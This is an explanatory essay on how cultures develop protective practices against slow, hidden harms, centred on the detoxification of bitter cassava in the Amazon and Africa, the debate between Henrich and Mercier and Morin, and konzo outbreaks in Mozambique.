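# How cultures came to guard against slow, invisible harms, and when they failed

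## Slow harms and practices learned by copying

*Bitter taste receptors* reports that about 500 million people in the tropics depend for calories on cassava, or manioc, a starchy root that can release cyanide when eaten. A cook can taste the bitterness that tends to accompany the poison, so she can tell right away whether cooking has removed the bitterness. But a root that no longer tastes bitter can still contain enough cyanide to cause nerve damage over years of meals, and she cannot see that damage happening. Some peoples of the Amazon have nonetheless lived on the bitter varieties for thousands of years without signs of chronic poisoning, because they prepared the root in ways that remove most of the cyanide, even though they did not know the chemistry.

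Damage of this kind is a delayed harm, one that appears months, years or a generation after its cause, so people don't easily connect the two. The Amazonian way of preparing cassava is a protective practice, a custom that lowers the risk of some harm whether or not anyone follows it for that reason. Bitterness is an immediate cue, something a person notices at once that accompanies a hidden harm or benefit. Other customs lasted even though they did harm. Physicians bled their patients for some two thousand years, usually harming them, and any account of how people came to guard against dangers they did not understand must also explain why bloodletting lasted.

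### Why trial and error fails

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), Harvard evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich imagines a cook who decides to think for herself. She reasons that the work is meant to remove the bitter taste, drops the steps that seem to add nothing, and finds that the taste still goes. She also has more time for her children. Everything she can observe supports the change, because the illness it causes arrives years or decades later. The chapter is excerpted in University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*.

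By then the cook has many other things to blame, because her family has also had fevers, bad harvests and quarrels with neighbours. Chance makes the cause even harder to spot, since a slow poison seldom harms everyone who takes it. Suppose, for illustration, that the full preparation leaves each person a 1 in 100 chance of disease over ten years, and that the shortcut doubles it to 2 in 100. The chance that nobody in a household of eight falls ill is then about 92 percent with the full preparation and about 85 percent with the shortcut, so most cooks would see no case either way. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of significance, a statistician would need to follow roughly 2,300 people in each group for ten years.

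Medicine has the same difficulty even when the outcome comes quickly. Many patients recover whatever the healer does, and some die after the best available treatment. *The Agential View of Misfortune* points out that judging most remedies therefore takes controlled experiments, large samples and careful records of every outcome. A protective practice that works also removes the evidence for it. Children who grow up where the preparation works will rarely meet anyone with the disease, so they cannot see from experience why the tedious steps matter.

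### How a population changes its customs

A population may be able to learn what no single cook can. Cultural evolution is change over time in a population's beliefs and practices, as people learn from one another and copy some more than others. Two pairs of researchers, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, and Boyd and Richerson, formulated the idea mathematically in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources*. They borrowed their tools from the study of genes.

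The process has three requirements, which Vallinder illustrates in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* with the length of hunters' arrows. The first is variation, meaning that hunters don't all use the same length. The second is inheritance, in the loose sense that learners end up with something like what they observed, even if they average the arrows of three good hunters. The third is differences in success, meaning that some lengths bring in more game and spread as a result. New variants can come from mistakes or from people who deliberately change a practice before passing it on.

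The last requirement is hard to meet when a harm is slow. A bad custom can become less common because the people who keep it die young or raise fewer children to carry it on, even if no one notices the harm. It can also become less common because others see its followers doing badly and copy someone else. The second process is much faster, but it requires a visible difference between the healthy and the sick while people can still choose whom to copy.

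It therefore matters a good deal whom people copy. Much of what anyone knows comes from parents, and a child who copies its parents faithfully will keep their good and bad habits alike. Conformist transmission is a tendency to adopt the most common practice at a rate higher than its share of the population. If three in five neighbours soak their grain overnight, a person who copies one at random has a 60 percent chance of soaking it, and a conformist has a higher chance. In one of Boyd and Richerson's models, learning has already made the better practice common in each place, so conformity helps people by protecting them from the worse variants that migrants bring in. But conformity can preserve a good practice only if it is already common, and it preserves a common bad practice just as well.

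Payoff-biased imitation means copying those who visibly do better, in health, wealth, skill or number of children. Where skill is hard to judge, people often fall back on prestige bias, copying those whom others respect and defer to. These are the two copying strategies that could in principle link a custom's spread to its effects. Researchers have documented at least 26 strategies in all, according to *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, which traces several of them to a single process, ordinary learning from reward. If that is right, people learn whom to copy partly from the rewards of their past copying, and they would learn little from a reward that comes ten years late.

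Copying does not benefit a population just because it saves individuals the effort of learning for themselves. The theorist Rogers showed this with a model that *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) explains in plain terms. Imitators avoid the work of finding things out, so their numbers grow. As they grow, more of them copy people who copied other people, and in a changing world the information they get is more likely to be out of date. Imitators multiply until they have no advantage left, and the population ends up adapting no better than one in which nobody copies. Boyd and Richerson argued that this result can change if people copy only when their own evidence is poor, if small improvements accumulate over generations, or if learners choose successful teachers.

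Vallinder describes a model of when custom deserves more weight than personal judgement. In the model, farming works better in a wet environment and foraging in a dry one. A few rainy years can mislead someone in a dry place into farming, and copying the previous generation corrects the error. If people seldom move between wet and dry places, they do best to copy most of the time and trust their own observations only when these are very clear. Copying is worthless if people move so often that the previous generation's environment has no bearing on their own.

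### Henrich's claim

Henrich concluded from this work that populations can accumulate practices that work very well but are causally opaque, meaning that their users cannot tell why the steps work or which of them matter. In his words, "cultural evolution is often much smarter than we are". It follows that, in many matters of survival, a person who keeps a step she cannot explain will do better than one who relies on her own reasoning and drops it.

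The mechanism requires surprisingly little intelligence. Boyd and colleagues give the example of a man whose bow doesn't shoot as far as his uncle's. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less, and has a different plait in the sinew. The nephew copies all three features, although only the plait makes a difference. Copying the useless features adds noise, but better plaits will spread as long as bows that have them reliably shoot farther. A learner who copies the bow from one expert and the plait from another may even end up with a better bow than either expert had, without anyone inventing anything.

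Their best evidence comes from the Arctic. In 1846 John Franklin's well-supplied British expedition became trapped in the ice at King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years, and every man died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there in 1903 and 1904, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs, and survived. The Polar Inuit of Greenland lost such knowledge when an epidemic in the 1820s killed their older, more knowledgeable members. For about forty years they had no kayaks or bows, which they remembered but could not rebuild, until visitors from Baffin Island showed them how.

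This strongly supports the view that people depend on knowledge they could not work out alone. It is weaker evidence about delayed harms, because a hunter with a bad harpoon goes hungry the same week and his neighbours can see it. Vallinder retells a case in which the harm was somewhat slower. In 1860 a party of explorers in the Australian interior learned to find the nardoo plant and bake bread from it, as local Aboriginal people did, but without the full preparation. The bread seemed a dependable food while they grew weaker, and some of them died. Their decline was still quick compared with a disease that takes a decade.

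Boyd and colleagues admit that trust in custom also has a drawback. People who copy against their own judgement will adopt any common behaviour that their own inferences do not clearly contradict, and those inferences are unlikely to contradict a practice whose harm is delayed. The same disposition that keeps a cook grating and soaking would have kept a patient offering his arm to be bled. Trust alone cannot explain why one population ended up with the protective custom and another with the damaging one, so some other process must also be involved.

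Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, ask Henrich why the practices people copy most should be the ones that work best. They grant that copying the old might help, because the old have had longer to improve their tools, but then the improvement comes as much from individual trial and error as from blind selection. Copying the prestigious helps only if prestige goes to those with better practices, and people often gain it in other ways, such as by being generous. Clarke and Heyes think some positive correlation between whom people copy and what works would be enough, but they want Henrich to show where it comes from. Scott Alexander had a similar unease in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. He granted that trial and error and imitation of the successful must have been involved, but wondered whether that is a satisfying explanation.

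### Rival explanations of the same customs

People may simply follow immediate cues. Bitterness is an important gauge of food safety, and *Bitter taste receptors* treats cassava as the model example. If people dislike bitter food and process it until the bitterness is gone, they may remove a slow poison without generations of selection. This explanation is simple, and it predicts that people should be protected only from harms the cue reveals. Henrich responds with the example of his cook, who faithfully goes by taste and poisons her family.

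People may also observe and reason more than Henrich allows. Tooby, Cosmides and Pinker have argued that humans succeed by working out cause and effect on the spot and sharing what they learn. *Farmers’ perceptions on the causes of cassava root bitterness* reports that farmers in the Mtwara region of Tanzania blamed bitter roots on the soil and on leaving the plants too long in the ground. Crop research agrees that a plant's age can affect its poison content, but none of the studies the paper cites found that roots grow more bitter with age. The farmers had noticed a relevant variable but may have misread its effect. The reason for a custom can also be lost. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* describes how teachers pass on an instruction without the reason, until followers know only that it is the right thing to do. If a cook today cannot explain a step, that is therefore weak evidence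 that nobody ever could.

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning*, measured how much reasoning adds to copying. They placed 900 people in chains of five, where each person could see the latest solutions in the chain and what these had earned. Some participants adjusted weights on a wheel and watched it roll down a track. Others moved abstract sliders with the same hidden pattern of rewards. The rest used sliders with rewards assigned to the settings at random, so there was no pattern to understand. Earnings rose down the chains in all three conditions. People earned about 11 pence more per trial with the patterned sliders than with the random ones, though part of this was luck, because people like symmetrical settings and symmetrical wheels happen to roll. In a second experiment that removed this advantage, the difference was about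 4 pence. So copying can improve a technique without insight, and insight speeds up the early gains. However, every participant learned the result of each attempt straight away, which a cook cannot do with a slow poison.

The remaining rival explanation is cultural attraction, the tendency of beliefs and practices to drift towards forms that people find easy to accept, remember or reinvent, whether or not they work. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 480 people to feed nine virtual plants with coloured nutrients and leave advice for the next group. The best solution was one cheap blue nutrient per plant. When the plants were grey, scores rose by about 17 points a generation over four generations. When the plants were coloured, many people matched the nutrients to the colours, at about five times the cost of the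 best solution, and scores did not improve significantly. These participants chose the highest scorer as their model 78 percent of the time, slightly more often than those with grey plants, but this did not help because nearly everyone they could imitate was trying some version of the same attractive idea. In an earlier version of the experiment, where participants could not see scores when choosing a model, neither condition improved significantly. This version most resembles life with a delayed harm, where people cannot readily see whose practices work, so its result is a reason not to expect too much of imitation alone.

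### What copying would need

If copying did produce customs against slow harms, three conditions should have helped: many generations, a stable environment, and imitation of successful people. Time matters because one generation may see the outcome of a slow harm only once. Stability matters because, as O'Madagain and Tomasello (2021) argue in reply to Henrich in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, copying without reasons can keep working while the situation stays the same, but when the materials or surroundings change, a person usually has to know why a technique worked in order to adapt it.

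*Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025) reports an experiment in which six generations of participants, 1,093 people in all, chose baits for fishing and left advice. Participants got no useful information about which fish were valuable, so they could not judge their own choices. The experimenters knew, and passed on the advice of better performers more often. When each bait kept catching the same fish, nearly all the final messages named a bait, and choices improved over the generations. When the baits switched fish between generations, people more often wrote about which fish to aim for, and choices did not reliably improve. A population can therefore get better at something without its members ever seeing the benefit, provided conditions stay the same and advice from successful people spreads more widely.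 The experimenters arranged both conditions. Outside the laboratory, people have to be able to recognise who is successful, or bad customs have to reduce the number of people who follow them.

Seven cases test these conditions: bitter cassava in the Amazon and then in Africa, maize, food taboos in pregnancy, incest taboos, the brain disease kuru among the Fore of Papua New Guinea, and bloodletting. The same question now arises for AI systems that learn from one another and for societies adjusting to AI.

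## Bitter cassava in the Amazon

A whole cassava root contains almost no free cyanide. Its cells hold the cyanide in a compound called linamarin, which they keep apart from linamarase, an enzyme in the cell walls. Grating or chewing breaks the cells open and mixes the two. The enzyme then splits linamarin into glucose and acetone cyanohydrin, an unstable compound that breaks down into acetone and hydrogen cyanide (Schrenk, Bignami and colleagues, 2019, *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*). A gram of linamarin releases about 109 milligrams of hydrogen cyanide.

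The reaction protects the plant from animals that bite into it, but it also gives a cook a way to remove the poison. Hydrogen cyanide boils at about 26°C, so much of it evaporates in a tropical kitchen, and it dissolves so easily in water that rinsing removes a good deal more. Linamarin is far more stable, so a cook has to release the cyanide from it first. Boiling a whole root works badly because the heat destroys the enzyme while the cells are still intact. Much of the linamarin then stays in the food, and gut bacteria can release the cyanide later.

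Cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, and the brain and heart suffer first because they need so much of it. Schrenk and colleagues put the lethal dose at between 0.5 and 3.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Fresh bitter roots often contain the equivalent of 100 to 500 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram, according to *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots*. A 60-kilogram adult could therefore reach the bottom of the lethal range by eating about 60 grams of raw root containing 500 milligrams per kilogram. *Edible Tubers as a Source of Bioactive Compounds in Baked Goods* reports that a large dose causes nausea, vomiting, dizziness and laboured breathing within minutes. Because the symptoms come so quickly, people can learn from them without any theory of poison.

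Small doses are much harder to learn from. The body uses sulphur from dietary protein to turn cyanide into thiocyanate, a less toxic substance that it can excrete. Thiocyanate disturbs the thyroid, so people who live on poorly prepared cassava and get little iodine may develop goitre, a swelling of the neck. Researchers have also linked long exposure to nerve disorders, including konzo, a paralysis of the legs seen in parts of Africa. Schrenk and colleagues screened hundreds of publications but could not set a safe long-term intake because there was too little data. They added that nobody has worked out what part cyanide plays in the nerve damage.

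### The Tukanoan procedure

The anthropologist Darna Dufour has studied how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon make bitter cassava safe to eat. Henrich based his best-known example on her work, in the chapter that the University of Notre Dame excerpts.

A woman begins by scraping the roots and grating them to a wet pulp. Wooding and Peña (2024), in *Cassava*, report that people along the Amazon grate the roots on boards studded with fish teeth or chips of rock or, more often today, on a rough sheet of tin. Grating is the most important step chemically because it mixes the enzyme with the linamarin throughout the root. An animal's chewing would do roughly the same, but grating releases the gas into the air instead of the stomach.

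Next she washes and squeezes the pulp, which separates it into fibre, starch and liquid. The liquid contains dissolved cyanide and cyanohydrin, so she boils it before anyone drinks it. Boiling helps at this point because the enzyme has already released much of the cyanide, which the heat can drive off. *Total and Free Hydrogen Cyanide Content and Profile of Bioactive Amines* describes a similar treatment in northern Brazil, where cooks let the starch settle out, leave the remaining liquid to ferment for up to a day, and cook it into a broth called tucupi.

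The fibre and starch then sit for two more days before a Tukanoan woman bakes them into bread. During that time, the remaining linamarin continues to break down and the mixture ferments. The whole job takes about a quarter of her day.

The cognitive scientists Mercier and Morin recount in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* that Dufour measured the cyanide at successive stages and found that it fell at each one until very little remained. Overall, she found that Amazonian methods remove 97 to 99 percent of it. A root that started with 500 milligrams per kilogram would end up with 5 to 15 milligrams for every kilogram of fresh root. Codex, the international food standards body, allows 10 milligrams per kilogram in cassava flour. The comparison is rough, since bread contains less water than a fresh root, but it puts the Tukanoan method close to a limit that regulators chose with the help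 of laboratory tests.

### Why anyone grows the poisonous kind

People can eat sweet varieties of cassava after simply boiling or roasting them, so a family that grew only these could avoid most of the danger. Wilson and Dufour's *Why “Bitter” Cassava?* (2002) tested whether bitter varieties produce more food, which would help explain why people grow them anyway. The bitter varieties yielded more both in ten Tukanoan gardens and in a control garden. Wilson and Dufour thought this was most likely because bitter plants resist insects or disease. In experiments, a burrowing bug that attacks the roots failed to develop on plants with a lot of cyanide, which supports their explanation. The protection is incomplete, since a mealybug that specialises in cassava feeds on the plant without trouble.

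When Tukanoan women choose what to plant, though, they think mostly about the food they want to make from the roots, more than about yield, as Wilson and Dufour (2017) found in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*. Wilson and Dufour suggest that women can ignore yield today because earlier growers had already selected plants that produce enough. People today may therefore hardly notice a benefit that mattered a great deal in the past.

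Processing also makes cassava last longer. The roots keep well in the ground but spoil quickly once dug up, while flour and bread can be stored. People sometimes grate and press sweet roots for this reason alone. So the quarter of a day that Tukanoan women spend on cassava overstates the time they spend making it safe, because part of that work is for storage.

This second use suggests a different history of the recipe. The archaeologist Manuel Arroyo-Kalin has proposed that people grew sweet cassava first and began grating and draining it when they settled down and wanted food they could store. This treatment happened to remove cyanide, so growers no longer had a reason to weed out the more poisonous plants, which resisted pests better. Bitter varieties would then have spread among people who already knew how to make them safe.

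If that is right, the protective practice came before the harm, so nobody had to notice chronic poisoning, and no population had to suffer it for generations while a cure spread. This is still a hypothesis, because geneticists have not yet settled how the sweet and bitter varieties are related. The hypothesis also explains only how the practice could have begun. Once the roots had become poisonous, cooks still had to keep up the long version of the recipe, including any steps that seemed to add nothing.

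### Henrich's explanation

Henrich's argument is mainly about the steps his imagined cook drops. He considers them causally opaque because nobody would get sick the evening they ate the bread, whether the cook had let the dough rest for two days or baked it at once.

He attributes the survival of the full recipe to payoff-biased imitation and prestige bias. Over many years, households that let the dough rest longer would have fewer goitres, healthier adults and more surviving children than those that cut the resting short. Neighbours and relatives would tend to copy the healthier households' whole routine, including the resting. Over enough generations the full recipe would become common, and trust in custom would then maintain it.

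Psychologists have good evidence for this trust. In a typical experiment, someone shows a participant how to get a toy or a snack out of a box and includes several steps that do nothing. Children and adults copy the useless steps too, even when they are alone and even after an experimenter has told them to leave out anything irrelevant. They copy more of these steps when the demonstrator is older or has more prestige. Researchers found the same tendency among people in the Kalahari Desert who lived by foraging until recent decades.

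These experiments make it believable that a Tukanoan girl would keep a step she couldn't explain, but they don't show that she copied the healthier households. Showing that would require comparing households that rest their dough for different lengths of time, and finding that those with the longer rest are healthier and copied more often. The argument from cassava is instead that selection among households must have produced the recipe because the recipe works. That inference is fair only if the other explanations fail.

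### Mercier and Morin's explanation

Mercier and Morin think a simpler explanation works. They divide the recipe by what a cook can notice. The early steps take nearly all the labour and remove most of the cyanide. They also make the food much less bitter and prevent violent sickness soon after the meal, so a woman who skipped them would notice the difference the same day. These techniques were hard to invent, and Mercier and Morin agree that one person was unlikely to invent them alone. But cooks can easily see the benefit, so they don't need blind faith to keep using them.

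Mercier and Morin wrote to Dufour to ask whether the resting days affected the taste. She answered that the delay improves the fermentation and gives the bread a more sourdough-like flavour, and that people prefer the more bread-like texture it produces. Tukanoans often remarked on how well a particular woman made her bread. Dufour described the last steps as "costly in time, but not effort." The cook just has to leave the dough alone for a couple of days.

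Her answer undermines the most popular version of the cassava story, in which women toil for hours at steps with no apparent purpose. The hours go into grating and washing, whose purpose is obvious. The part whose protective purpose is hard to see takes very little work, and it makes better bread. If people praise the woman who makes the best bread, a girl has good reason to copy her, even if neither of them knows about nerve damage.

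Mercier and Morin are less exact about the procedure. They say the cassava rests after it has been boiled and has lost its bitterness, but in Henrich's account the women boil only the liquid and leave the washed fibre and starch to sit. How bitter those solids are when the resting begins therefore matters to the argument, and neither side gives a figure.

A human study that Schrenk and colleagues rely on suggests that a single dose of about 0.1 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram of body weight keeps the level in the blood at or below the point where poisoning may begin. For a 60-kilogram adult, that is about 6 milligrams. If a cook removed only 90 percent of the cyanide from a very bitter root, 6 milligrams would remain in about 120 grams of it, which is less than a meal. If she removed 98 percent, a person would have to eat about 600 grams to get that much. The safe amount is probably larger,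 because heat destroys the enzyme and the remaining cyanide then comes out more slowly. Even so, a careless cook with the worst roots might well have made her family feel ill at once. Henrich's example of a cook who gets no such warning may therefore apply only to milder roots or to the last few percent of the poison.

Taste also gives some guidance, at least before cooking. In *Bitter taste in cassava roots correlates with cyanogenic glucoside levels*, Chiwona-Karltun, Brimer and colleagues (2004) studied farmers in Malawi who sort their plants into bitter and "cool" varieties. Roots from the bitter plants averaged 153 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram, compared with 29 for the cool ones, and taste scores accounted for about two thirds of the variation between roots. A farmer can therefore tell quite well which roots need careful treatment.

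### Whether the taste came first

Mercier and Morin concede that the liking for sour bread may itself come from custom. People everywhere dislike the bitterness of raw cassava, but many other tastes depend on upbringing, and Dufour was careful to call the taste for sour bread a strong cultural preference. Tukanoans may have first let their dough rest because everyone else did, and come to enjoy the sour bread because they grew up with it. In that case, conformity would explain the taste, and Henrich's explanation would still hold.

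Chilli peppers, a parallel case in Henrich's own chapter, cause pain, and babies and many adults reject them. Yet people who grow up where everyone eats chillies come to love them. Children in the Mexican highlands acquire the liking gradually and without pressure, because they want to be like the people they admire. Slightly sour bread is less unpleasant than a burning mouth, so custom can surely make people enjoy it too.

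Mercier and Morin propose an experiment to settle the matter. Researchers would bake bread from cassava dough that had rested for a few days and from dough that had not, then offer both to people from several cultures. If people who had never eaten Tukanoan bread preferred the rested kind, taste alone could have established the practice. If they had no preference or preferred the fresh kind, the Tukanoan preference would appear to be learned.

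The experiment would tell us more about how the practice began than about why it lasts. Whether Tukanoans' taste for sour bread is inborn or acquired, a woman who skips the resting today gets bread that her family likes less, and she finds out as soon as they eat it. This gives people a reason to keep a step whose health benefit they can't see, so the step no longer depends on faith in tradition or on noticing which households are healthier.

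Taste can't explain why the bread people like is also the safer bread. Part of the answer is that the dough turns sour during the same days in which more of the linamarin breaks down. This may be a lucky coincidence. Or populations that happened to prefer fresh, sweet bread may have done worse and changed their ways or dwindled, in which case selection acted on the taste and the taste maintained the recipe. The evidence from the Tukanoans doesn't rule this out. If it is true, Henrich is right about the origin of the practice, and Mercier and Morin are right about why cooks keep following it.

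The recipe may also explain less of Amazonians' good health than both sides assume. *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems* emphasises that the body needs nutrients, above all protein rich in sulphur, to detoxify the traces of cyanide that remain in the finished food. Many peoples of the Amazon eat a lot of fish, which supplies the sulphur and also the iodine that protects the thyroid. Several African methods of preparing cassava remove about as much cyanide as the Amazonian ones, yet chronic poisoning occurs in Africa and is almost unknown in the Amazon. Nobody seems to have measured cyanide or thiocyanate levels in Amazonians' blood, so it's hard to say how much of their good health comes from the last two days of resting and how much from eating fish.

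### Deliberate changes to the recipe

The cassava story became popular well beyond anthropology, often as a warning to people who trust their own reasoning. In June 2019, two weeks after Slate Star Codex reviewed Henrich's book, Benjamin Hoffman replied with *Reason isn't magic* on LessWrong, an internet forum about human reasoning. His post retells the usual version of the story, in which the Portuguese took the plant to Africa but skipped the tedious steps, and people there slowly fell ill.

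This story is an unfair test of reason against tradition. It compares a newcomer's shortcut with a method that the plant's first growers had centuries to develop, and it assumes that they didn't develop it by reasoning. People also retell the story because intuition fails in it, so it isn't evidence of how often intuition fails in general.

One commenter on Hoffman's post went further, arguing that the Amazonian method came from careful observation, deliberate tinkering and conscious teaching. Badly prepared cassava can make people sick within hours, so cooks could learn from their mistakes. Growers also bred the plant for thousands of years, which they could hardly have done without knowing what they wanted from it. An oral tradition could later have lost the reasons for particular steps but kept the steps. The commenter also wondered whether Amazonians might have evolved a greater tolerance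 for cyanide, but called this pure conjecture.

Breeding does show that growers paid close attention. Wooding and Peña found more than 70 varieties of cassava in gardens along the Amazon and its tributaries in Peru, differing in size, growth rate and level of poison. Growers keep track of the varieties and select the ones they want. But a person can breed for size or flavour without knowing anything about goitre, and sickness within hours reveals only acute poisoning. Like Mercier and Morin's argument, the commenter's is strong on the early steps, but it adds little on the slow harm. Wooding and Peña write that nobody knows how people first solved the problem.

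Better evidence of deliberate adjustment comes from the present day. The Parikwene, or Palikur, live in French Guiana and Brazil and eat cassava at almost every meal, mostly as couac, a coarse roasted flour made from bitter roots. Diabetes has become common among them. *Adaptations in the transformation of cassava* (2023) reports on 75 interviews with 101 people, both Parikwene and health workers, in 2017 and 2018. Many Parikwene believed their doctors were blaming couac for the disease. They could hardly give it up, so they changed how they made it.

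The usual method has two fermentations. People soak some of the roots in water, mix them with freshly grated ones, and leave the mixture to ferment again. About a day of the second fermentation gives sweet couac, and two days or more give an acidic kind. In 35 of the 48 interviews with Parikwene, people said that acidic couac was better for diabetics, and many diabetics had switched to it. The change seems to have begun gradually by the early 2010s. According to one man, an elder in his community advised diabetics to eat the acidic kind, which made them feel better, but some grew tired of the taste. People then developed a version between the two, which was so new that it had no name in their language.

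Their reasons for this came partly from their own medicine and partly from the clinic. Parikwene regard diabetes as a sweet and hot illness, and they treat hot illnesses with sour things. They also watched for symptoms such as a dry mouth, sudden weakness and sweating after eating, and checked their blood sugar with a glucometer. One participant said the glucometer showed a clear difference between the two kinds of couac. It is uncertain whether they are right, because nobody has measured how quickly acidic couac raises blood sugar under controlled conditions. Fermentation does break down starch and sugar, but one study of other cassava foods found that the method of preparation made no difference to their effect on blood sugar.

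*Adaptations in the transformation of cassava* is strong evidence that people who live on cassava don't simply repeat what their ancestors did. The people it describes changed a basic recipe within about a decade, compared the results and adjusted it again when the taste put people off. But they had unusually good feedback. Although diabetes does its damage over years, a glucometer gives a reading soon after a meal, and the symptoms they watched for appear nearly as fast. Tukanoan cooks never had a device that could measure the cyanide left in their bread.

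Parikwene families who chose sour couac for the sake of their blood sugar may also have eaten less cyanide, without intending to. Fermentation alone can cut the cyanide in cassava by 70 to 95 percent, so the longer fermentation of sour couac probably leaves less cyanide in it.

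## Bitter cassava in Africa and what hunger and markets did to its preparation

Cassava reached Africa about 400 years ago, mostly without the Amazonian way of preparing it. This is close to a natural experiment in what happens when people receive a poisonous root but no custom for dealing with it. BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* follows Henrich and argues that poisonings still occur in Africa because people there have had little time to learn, so their cultural learning is incomplete and they take shortcuts. *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems* argues that African farmers' lack of choices matters more than a lack of knowledge.

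If the first explanation is right, poisoning should be worst where bitter cassava is new and fade over the generations. If the second is right, poisoning should also break out among people who have long prepared the root safely, whenever hunger or the need for money makes them hurry. Both patterns have occurred. But the comparison with Amazonia is imperfect, because the Africans who fell ill also had less fish and meat than many Amazonians and often lived through drought or war.

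### The African methods

In much of the Congo basin, women soak the roots in ponds or streams for several nights. The roots ferment and soften, and their cells break down, which lets the enzyme reach the linamarin, much as it does in grated pulp. The women then dry the roots, pound them into flour and stir the flour into boiling water to make fufu, a stiff porridge. West Africans make gari by grating the roots, fermenting and pressing the pulp, and roasting it. Where water is scarce, as in parts of Mozambique and Tanzania, people dry the roots in the sun, and some first heap them for a few days to ferment.

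*Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* reports that soaking and sun-drying the roots, or making them into gari, removes about 98 percent of the cyanide, and that crushing them before drying removes 96 to 99 percent. African farmers therefore found good methods within a few centuries at most, although nobody recorded how.

Drying roots whole or split works much less well because many of the cells stay intact. *Processing of cassava roots to remove cyanogens* (2005) calculates that sun-dried or heap-fermented flour can meet the international limit of 10 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram only if the fresh roots contain just 12 to 32 milligrams per kilogram. Bitter roots often contain ten times as much. Gari ends up with less than an eighth as much cyanide as heap-fermented flour and less than a sixteenth as much as sun-dried flour.

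Even a good method can leave too much cyanide in flour made from very bitter roots. Roughly three kilograms of fresh root make one kilogram of flour. If a cook removes 98 percent of the cyanide from roots that contain 500 milligrams per kilogram, her flour still has about 30 milligrams per kilogram.

### Konzo and the slower diseases

Konzo is a paralysis of the legs that sets in within a week in someone who seemed healthy, and sometimes begins during a long walk or a day's work. The legs become stiff and their reflexes exaggerated. The damage gets no worse afterwards, but it is permanent. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* (Banea, Bradbury and colleagues, 2015) combines figures from eight studies, in which about two thirds of patients could walk unaided, a quarter needed one or two sticks, and the rest could not walk.

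In *Konzo*, Nzwalo and Cliff (2011) counted 6,788 reported cases up to 2009, about half of them in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The true number is certainly higher, since the disease strikes poor people in remote places. An unofficial estimate for that country alone was 100,000 in 2000. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* reports that between 1 and 5 percent of people in affected areas usually have the disease, and at times as many as 20 percent. Most patients are children over three or women of childbearing age. Men may be safer because they find more to eat besides cassava.

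Patients have typically spent several weeks eating little except cassava high in cyanide. Nobody has established the exact dose. Researchers have measured 115 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram in badly prepared flour. A 60-kilogram woman who ate half a kilogram of that flour a day would take in about 57 milligrams of cyanide, or nearly 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight. That would be within the lethal range if her body absorbed it all at once, but she would eat it over several meals, and the food releases it gradually.

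How much protein a person eats also seems to affect whether they become paralysed. In three outbreaks, in Mozambique, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, people of the same ethnic group living five kilometres from the affected villages had almost no konzo. Banea, Bradbury and colleagues attribute this to their eating fish from the sea or Lake Victoria and, in the Congolese case, animals from the forest.

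They also fitted an equation that predicts how common konzo is in a village from the residents' cyanide intake and malnutrition. The equation adds little to this evidence. They fitted it to only six villages, and the village with the highest predicted rate had the lowest actual rate, perhaps because it had a health centre and clean water.

Nzwalo and Cliff are cautious about blaming cyanide for konzo. Patients do tend to have more cyanide in their blood, but most of the evidence compares whole communities, and no other source of cyanide is known to cause this kind of paralysis. Linamarin itself or another of its breakdown products may do the damage. Konzo is therefore more firmly linked to badly prepared cassava than to cyanide.

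Goitre, which also depends on a shortage of iodine, and tropical ataxic neuropathy are separate diseases. The neuropathy mainly affects older people who have eaten smaller amounts of cyanide for many years. *Plant cyanogenic glycosides* lists its symptoms as a painful tongue, failing sight, deafness and an unsteady walk caused by loss of sensation. It is endemic in some communities in south-western Nigeria, where Onabolu, Oluwole and colleagues studied how cooks could remove more of the poison from gari (*Processing factors affecting the level of residual cyanohydrins in gari*, 2002).

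Konzo, which appears within weeks, is rare in West Africa, so gari seems to protect people from it while still exposing some of them to a disease that takes decades to develop. Few Nigerians suspect that gari can harm them. *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems* cites a survey in which more than 90 percent of farmers and 70 percent of food processors did not think of cassava or the foods made from it as toxic.

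### Drought and war in Mozambique

People in Nampula province, in northern Mozambique, never had a way of preparing cassava that left much margin for error. Most dry the roots in the sun, with or without fermenting them first. In a thesis on the province's cassava, Tivana found an average of 64 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram in flour from unfermented roots and 34 in flour from fermented ones. *Processing of cassava roots to remove cyanogens* reports that in an average year only 14 percent of flour samples from the province met the limit of 10 milligrams per kilogram, while 6 percent contained more than 100. In a year of low rainfall, 43 to 65 percent contained more than 100.

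In 1981, during a severe drought, more than 1,100 people in Mozambique developed konzo, according to *Konzo and continuing cyanide intoxication from cassava in Mozambique* (2011). Health workers first suspected a virus, and it took two months of searching for patients to learn how far the disease had spread. Hans Rosling, a Swedish doctor in Nampula, was so worried about chemical weapons that he sent his wife and children away. The BBC credits his colleague, the epidemiologist Julie Cliff, with working out that the patients had been eating partly processed cassava.

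Other crops failed in the drought, so people ate almost nothing but cassava. Cassava plants produce more cyanide when they are short of water, so even the usual method would have left more poison in the flour, and hungry families also shortened the drying.

Rosling gave another cause in *Factfulness*, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Mercier and Morin's article. The government was buying processed cassava at the highest price ever, and poor farmers sold everything they had. They came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field.

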